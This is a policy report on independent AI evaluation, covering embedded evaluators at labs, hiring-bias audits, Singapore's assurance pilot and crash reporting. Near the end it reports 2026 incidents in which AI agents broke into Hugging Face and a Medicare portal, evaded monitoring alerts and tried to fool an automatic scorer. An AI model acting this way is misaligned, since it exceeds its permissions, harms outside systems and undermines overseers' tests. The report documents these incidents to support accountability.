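- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
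- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both sides intend to hold a longer assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The evaluators can use some internal resources, such as training data and monitoring systems. They cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. He welcomes the work but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as meeting its promises under the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman pledged. Short pilots are a reasonable way to begin and could lead to wider access, but a researcher studying how an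 AI company makes safety decisions would still lack most of the necessary evidence.

Security terms exist because an evaluator with this much access could leak a company's most valuable information. Charnock and colleagues list background checks, company-owned devices, activity logs and limits on taking notes off site. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed two stricter measures: having company staff observe evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Observation could make employees less candid in interviews. The field is small, and METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a ban on overlapping work would make it harder for anyone to compare the two companies.

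Independence depends heavily on funding. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in charge of the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

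The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture's findings could still be accurate, but publishing a damaging report would put this wider commercial relationship at risk, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that had influenced the report's wording.

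Non-profit evaluators have a milder version of the problem. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic has discussed an arrangement in which METR would pay its own costs. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Evaluators and developers often come from the same small professional circle. Charnock and colleagues would not exclude everyone with such ties, because too few qualified people would remain. They recommend that evaluators disclose their ties, rotate between assignments, and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

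The agreement also needs to protect evaluators from lawsuits over work within its scope, which amounts to a contractual safe harbour. Charnock and colleagues add that the agreement should preserve the right to report wrongdoing to the authorities and set out what happens if a court demands the evaluator's records.

Employees who speak to evaluators may need protection too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot settle the question. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right about that, the evaluators who arrive under the November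 agreements will learn less from interviews, even if their formal access is good.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

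Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve whole reports and removed only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. A contract that Reuters saw allows a company to block the publication of confidential information, which is a broad power if the company decides what is confidential. The accounts are partly compatible, because a company can let evaluators reach their own conclusions and still block publication of the evidence for them.

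Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether any removal affected its conclusions. Companies might resist this because a detailed report could reveal weaknesses to attackers as well as the public.

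Companies' control over what evaluators could publish varied in earlier work. For a report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR did not need the companies' approval to publish, although it removed some supporting context without marking each omission. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

Apollo's November agreement comes fairly close to the recommendation. OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Unusually, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce has less freedom and cannot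 publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The three dismissed employees argue that such terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a personal quarrel with the company, but readers can check part of their criticism against the terms.

### Which laws oblige anyone to be tested

Most new American laws in this area concern independent verification organisations, outside bodies that would check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws and bills as of October 2026. The table adds the White House accord to this review, as described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

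| Measure | Status | What it sets up | Who must accept testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation for verification organisations | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | A state register of AI auditors | Nobody, but auditors must register by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | A pilot with up to five verification organisations | Nobody; companies can volunteer |
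| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers must accept an audit |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits of frontier models by federally licensed bodies | Nobody, as it is only a draft |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Assessments every six months by federally licensed bodies | Nobody yet; very large frontier developers if it passes |
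| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody; six companies signed voluntarily |

Among the enacted state laws, only the one in Illinois requires any AI company to accept outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring an audit of the company's compliance with the law itself, including its requirement to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor could therefore find that a company follows its published framework without independently testing any of its models.

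Supporters of the voluntary schemes can point to incentives. In Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. Buyers can see from California's designation which evaluators have shown the state their expertise, independence and methods, so a hospital or bank could require one of them to check a system before buying it. However, voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that expect to pass. Virginia has ordered only a study of whether verification organisations would be useful, and a bill in Ohio would create another voluntary licence.

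At the White House, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. The accord came with no new regulation. Each company can choose its own evaluator and negotiate the terms, which puts the evaluator in a weak position if it disagrees with the company.

These measures offer little to the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect. The federal discussion draft would shield licensed verification organisations from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues list protects a university researcher who tests a chatbot without a licence or an invitation.

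### Frontier models and everyday systems

Kalkar and colleagues support independent verification, but argue that lawmakers are designing it to serve the wrong groups. Most of the measures that name a target focus on models, and the mandatory ones focus on catastrophic risks. This gives developers great influence over what evaluators ask, which methods they use and what they can access. Employers, hospitals and public agencies get little evidence about the AI systems they use, and the people affected by those systems get little too. An evaluator can be formally independent and still spend all its time on questions that matter mainly to developers.

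Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would act only when a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that slowly worsened the mental health of thousands of users would not qualify, because the harm would come from none of those three sources.

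They propose instead to verify a particular use. A company may use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and only the screening may need an outside check. The result would apply to one version of one system in one setting, and would lapse if any of these changed significantly. Such checks need records from both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency could not give state auditors complete and timely data about its own algorithm because it depended on an outside supplier for it. They therefore want the law to require developers to share information with whoever evaluates a deployed system.

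All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in seeing the field of evaluation grow, but the table supports their reading of the laws. Connecticut's pilot is the clearest attempt to check whole systems, and it is voluntary. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software come from a separate, older law.

There is also a good case for starting with frontier developers. Charnock and colleagues focus on developers' internal use of AI because the risks are serious and can appear without warning, the pilots have shown that outsiders can assess them, and outsiders have almost no other way to see them. There are few frontier developers, and a flaw in one of their models can affect thousands of products. Qualified evaluators are scarce. If every employer with a chatbot needed one, the result would probably be many superficial checks,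 and Kalkar and colleagues themselves say that not every system needs independent verification.

The current state of evaluation science supports both sides. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and is one of Charnock's co-authors, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together, which is a reason to begin with models. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test setting. A good result for a model is therefore weak evidence of what will happen in a clinic that uses it.

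The two programmes overlap more than the dispute suggests. Brundage and colleagues want frontier audits to cover addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, as well as misuse and security. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and serves it to users, so it holds most of the records such an audit would need. An embedded evaluator could check that OpenAI had run outside researchers' classifiers on those records as agreed, but OpenAI's first four agreements do not include this.

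Access to an AI company does not give evaluators evidence about how other organisations use its models. Kalkar and colleagues note that the organisations that deploy AI hold the evidence about its real use, and that often nobody collects it. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could study how a model ranks invented job applications, but would find no record there of the applicants an employer had rejected.

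## Testing AI where it is used: New York's hiring audits and Singapore's assurance pilot

Two employers can use the same model to score job applicants and get different results. Suppose the model gives women slightly lower scores than equally good men. One employer reads every application before looking at the score, so it may interview as many women as before. The other rejects everyone who scores below 70 without reading their applications, and may interview far fewer. The developer could discover the gap in scores, but only the employers know how they use the scores.

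Government evaluators have reached a similar view. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* reports that, in discussions in December 2025, the directors of an international network on AI evaluation stressed that a good test has to fit the setting in which people use the system. Kalkar and colleagues point out that such a test also needs information from the developer that employers rarely have.

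### A precedent from housing

Researchers in the United States have long tested for discrimination without the consent of the people they test. Usually, two testers with similar incomes, one Black and one white, ask about the same home, and the researchers compare how the agent treats them. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, by Oduro and Kneese, describes large housing audits that researchers carried out with community organisations and the support of the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development. The audits revealed discrimination against Black buyers and renters. The researchers needed money and testers, but they did not need access to landlords' files.

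This method works less well on hiring software. Researchers can send an employer pairs of invented applications, but they see only an invitation or a rejection, so they cannot tell whether the software or a person made the decision. New York City tried to address this problem by requiring employers to commission a test themselves.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest in either,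 but does not need the city's approval.

Nearly all the duties fall on the employer. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the vendor is not responsible for the audit, although it may arrange one. It adds that the law requires no particular action in response to the results. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity may keep using the tool, unless that breaks other laws against discrimination.

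### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the number selected divided by the number who applied. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example, from which these rows come:

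| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Black men have a selection rate of 42.0% (95 of 226) and an impact ratio of about 0.806 (42.0% divided by 52.2%). The auditor must calculate these figures by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures matter because a comparison by sex alone can hide differences between groups of the same sex. In the city's example, women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.979, which suggests almost no difference from men.

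American regulators and courts often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that calls for a closer look. The ratio in the last row is just below 0.8, but that row covers only 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90. New York's rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, if they explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

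Many tools score applicants and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This comparison can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer uses. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if men hold all of the top 20 places, an employer who interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

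The rule also lets employers share an audit based on their combined data, if each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers can be hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose one employer selects 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, while a smaller one selects 20 of 40 men and 10 of 40 women. The smaller employer has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the combined ratio is 0.92. A pooled audit can therefore hide the differences between workplaces that a test in the workplace should find.

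The rules give auditors few instructions on the rest of their work, leaving them to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Auditors may not use software to guess applicants' race or sex, so they depend on employers having collected that information. If there is too little of it, they may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability among the problems they met when building software for these audits. The tools are also becoming more complicated. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026) covers a language model that interviews candidates by voice, and the auditors warn that their conclusions are subject to the limitations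 of their test setup.

### Who decides whether the law covers a tool

In practice, the employer decides whether the law applies. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city defined narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can conclude that the law does not apply, while a competitor who gives the same software's score the most weight needs an audit. Auditors may leave the question open. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) treats a model as if the law covered it, without determining whether it does.

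To test what job seekers could find, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months.

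Wright and colleagues could not tell whether any of the 373 employers for which the students found no posted audit had broken the law. Such an employer may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have done an audit and kept the results private, or posted them somewhere the students did not find. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who fail to.

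Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring software is fair, because employers can see their results before deciding whether to publish. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reason that a published audit showing bias could attract a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may advise that ignoring the city's law is less risky. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and note that discrimination cases can cost far more. They also point out that no federal body had promised to protect employers who published audits under a local law, so publishing exposed them to a legal risk they could avoid by staying silent.

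### Enforcement that waited for complaints

The city relied on complaints to find violations, but the people expected to complain had little information about the tools. The agency's guide asks them to give the tool's name and type and to explain the suspected violation. A candidate who received no notice would probably not know that the employer had used a tool. Even if she did, she could not know how much weight the employer had given its score, so she could not tell whether the law applied. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints by the time they published.

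In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the agency's own checks. The following counts from the audit are second-hand, taken from an IT supplier's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, and should be treated with some caution. The agency had received two complaints. It had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies. Staff on the city's helpline correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls.

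If those figures are right, better administration would have helped a lot. The agency and the state's auditors looked at the same companies and reached very different totals, so some problems were visible to anyone who checked carefully. But checking websites cannot reveal a tool that an employer has privately decided the law does not cover. To find such a tool, an inspector would need the employer's records of how it makes decisions.

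DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city's enforcement agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and advises employers to expect more structured enforcement. The New York City Council has since enacted *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The study may produce useful evidence, but the new law still leaves employers to decide whether Local Law 144 covers them. Illinois has a more direct rule. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

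### Singapore's pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the voluntary Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. Some pairs had already formed, and the foundation matched the others. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States, Germany and Taiwan.

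According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), an application could take part only if it used a language model or a similar model and was in use or being prepared for use. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users.

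Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Deployers listed inaccurate or incomplete output for 15 applications and unfair bias for five. The specific risks depended heavily on the setting. Fourtitude, which had a customer service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport wanted to know how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. A general safety benchmark would have covered neither concern well, and testers seldom used ready-made benchmarks except for general risks such as toxic content.

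### What the testers learned about real settings

The work at Changi General Hospital shows how a deployer can help a tester. The hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient under established guidelines. The testing firm, SoftServe, first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. It then added a test of whether the model had taken the right facts from the reports, and another that ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see what the recommendation should have been. When a recommendation was wrong, the team could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline. A tester with access only to the underlying model would have had neither the patients' records nor the expert.

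Experts also had to help choose the measures. A standard score for summary quality may give every fact equal weight, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless however good the rest is. Most testers used a language model to grade the output, because people could not read enough of it, and had human reviewers check the grades.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Historical records were scarce or needed new labels, and in five cases confidentiality, privacy or security rules were an obstacle. Many teams spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, much of it deciding what to test. Most then ran only a few hundred test cases. With 300 cases, a tester has about a 26% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies at least once.

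One of the testers underestimates how many tests it takes to catch a rare failure. In an essay in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. If failures occur independently, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing one, and 99.99% confidence would take roughly 92,000. Two of the testing firms ran tens or even hundreds of thousands of cases, but for most deployers a rare and serious fault could easily have gone unnoticed.

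### New York's measure in a Singaporean test

The pilot included one hiring tool, software from the Taiwanese company Mind Interview that scores candidates' answers to an employer's three most important interview questions. The testing firm Fairly AI invented candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers and compared their scores using New York's impact ratio, with 0.8 as the threshold (AI Verify Foundation, *Fairly AI x Mind*, 2025). Because the software's scores varied from one run to the next, the testers had to repeat the test and work out how many runs they needed.

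This test measures something different from a New York audit based on real applicants. Because the candidates' answers are identical, any consistent gap must come from their stated sex or race. But real candidates answer differently, and if the software marks down a way of speaking that is more common in one group, only data from real applicants will show it. An employer who wanted to know whether its hiring was fair would need both tests.

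No employer took part, however. Mind Interview, like four others of the 17 "deployers", sells its software to other companies. The pilot could therefore test how the tool scored candidates but not how a particular employer used the scores, which New York's law was meant to make public.

### What Singapore published, and what followed

The AI Verify Foundation released the main report and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, according to its *AI Assurance Roundtable*. These documents describe the risks, methods and difficulties. The organisers had chosen not to ask for the test results, and some deployers remained anonymous. The Mind Interview case study shows how to test such a tool and gives the threshold for the impact ratio, but it omits the ratio itself, so readers cannot tell whether the tool passed.

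A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes tests that last up to three months and end in a published case study or report. Applications must add something new to what the organisers know, and completing a test does not bring regulatory approval. By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13 case studies, so the total probably includes the 17 from the original pilot, which would mean that growth has been slow.

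The new cases are closer to the concerns of sociotechnical researchers. They include impress.ai's AI agent for hiring, the software that matches people to vacancies on the job site Jobstreet, and a chatbot that gives early emotional support to children and young people in Singapore. In May 2026, the government also announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, as participants in the pilot had requested. Accreditation could make results from different testers easier to compare, if someone outside the two companies can see them.

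### A weak duty and willing volunteers

Singapore's voluntary pilot tested 17 applications in about four months, while the students in New York found 18 audits among 391 employers that the law might have covered. These numbers do not show that voluntary testing works better, because nobody knows how many companies Singapore's organisers approached or how many stayed away. The volunteers were probably more careful than average, and their applications may have been safer, since 12 of the 17 served an organisation's own staff and 12 kept a person involved in the process. The pilot therefore offers almost no evidence about how often workplace AI goes wrong, though it is good evidence about how to test it.

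New York's law was supposed to cover employers who wouldn't volunteer for an audit. The few audits it produced include named employers and actual figures, often for real applicants, which Singapore's case studies lack. But employers could decide whether the law applied to them and could withhold a bad result at little risk, so the requirement worked much like a voluntary scheme. In one respect its selection was worse than Singapore's, because companies joined the pilot before they knew how the tests would turn out, whereas an employer in New York could see the audit before deciding whether to publish it.

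The publication of results explains much of the difference in companies' willingness to cooperate. Singapore's volunteers risked little because the organisers never saw their results. New York asked employers to publish figures that a rejected applicant could use in court. A city could instead have employers send every audit to the regulator, which would give researchers the figures without the companies' names. This would protect honest employers from some lawsuits, but it would also keep useful evidence from applicants who had suffered discrimination.

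A smaller change would address null compliance. The city could require every employer above a certain size to declare which hiring tools it uses, how much weight it gives them and why it thinks the law does or does not cover them. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the declarations and pay outside testers to examine some of the tools with the methods the Singapore teams developed. Researchers would then have a list of the tools in use, including those that employers consider exempt, and could begin to estimate how many of them discriminate.

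## Learning from accidents: crash reports for automated vehicles and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Accidents reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and they happen in real use, with habits and pressures that tests leave out. To learn from them, researchers need reports soon after the event, because companies overwrite logs, witnesses forget, and the same fault may do more damage in the meantime. They also need companies to record the same facts in the same format, or they cannot combine the reports. For serious cases, they need investigators who can examine the original records, since a company's summary may leave out what matters most.

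Incident reports also need a denominator, such as miles driven or hours of use. Suppose one company reports 10 incidents in 1 million hours of work by its AI agents, and another reports 100 in 50 million hours. The second company looks ten times worse if we compare only the number of incidents, but it is safer per hour, with two incidents per million hours compared with the first company's 10.

### The US crash-reporting order

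The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021 under its Standing General Order. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021), the order covers automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. NHTSA already had the power to demand information from vehicle companies, so it could issue the order without waiting for Congress.

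Manufacturers and operators must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without that window, the data would omit crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. At first, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. A 2023 amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

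NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and loosened these duties. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and must report minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly. NHTSA's chief counsel said the change would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process", as quoted in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). The amendment kept the order's structure, despite speculation, noted in Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, that the new administration would repeal the order.

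Consumer Reports objected most strongly to an exemption that means companies no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle needed towing. Companies must still report the crash if someone died or went to hospital, if an airbag opened, or if the vehicle hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. The exemption removes many moderately serious crashes from the reports, and these are frequent enough to reveal a pattern before someone dies. However, the reports on driver assistance were always uneven, because only some cars automatically notify their manufacturer of a crash.

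The order's future has been uncertain. Mondaq reported that it was once due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA had announced a rule to make it permanent. According to Truck Driver News, the agency asked the White House budget office in 2026 to reinstate approval of the data collection for three years.

NHTSA publishes the reports as a table that anyone can download. Each row is one company's account of one crash. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash and give different details, so counting rows can overstate the number of crashes. Companies can have some fields withheld as confidential business information, and Tesla has done this with its descriptions of what happened in each crash. The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drove.

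### What researchers learned from the crash reports

Waymo, the largest company with driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) combines that mileage with the mandatory crash reports. It covers the miles Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through January 2025. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers, calculated from public crash databases and matched to Waymo's vehicle types, kinds of road and locations.

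They examined three outcomes: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark for all three. The biggest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash.

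Kusano works for Waymo, so the company assessed its own safety. Outsiders can repeat the crash count because the reports are public, but the study relied on Waymo for the mileage.

The human crash rate is harder to check because drivers often settle minor crashes without calling the police, whereas Waymo has to report even small collisions. Researchers therefore raise the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and the size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on that adjustment. Crashes that set off an airbag are less likely to go unreported, and Waymo also had 91% fewer of those at junctions. Critics can also object that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars, and that a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. The average is a fair choice for a city that wants to know what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic,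 but a poor one for a careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi.

The study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death in the study's 56.7 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than that average.

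Even a study with these weaknesses is not possible for AI agents, because no one outside the developers has data on either incidents or hours of use. The Waymo study also depended on the company's cooperation. Waymo was legally required to report crashes, but it chose to share its mileage, and a company with a poor record would have less reason to do so.

### How Cruise's omission came to light

Crash reports are useful only if companies describe what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

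Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company also played a video of the crash at a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed its cars. The department said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole recording.

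The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports under the order. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no plan to deceive officials. Employees had expected officials to see the dragging in the video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. The company's leaders had also concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision. This explanation supports the idea that publicity can distort what companies report. But the omission was discovered because a second agency knew about the dragging and a recording existed, and Cruise was penalized because the order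 legally required an accurate report.

### Disclosure of the Hugging Face breach

When AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026, no equivalent order existed, so the companies involved decided what to disclose and when. OpenAI handled disclosure differently in two of its cases.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
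| OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| Detailed account published | 26 August | Government emails released on 23 November |

OpenAI might have stopped the Hugging Face breach before it began. OpenAI's August technical report shows that around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of a shared software service, and they took the service offline. The incident response leaders did not recognise how much the agents were communicating, and the tests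 resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July prompted an investigation in which OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face login details. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The companies made the connection by comparing the evidence each of them held.

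OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, only a day after making the connection, but its statement did not mention the alerts of June and early July. It also described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer who relied on OpenAI's account to prevent a similar attack might hide the answers more carefully but do nothing to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

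### Disclosure of the Medicare breach

In the other breach, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's national health insurance scheme, Medicare. It read non-public files without the agency noticing. OpenAI says the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers described the incident as low-impact.

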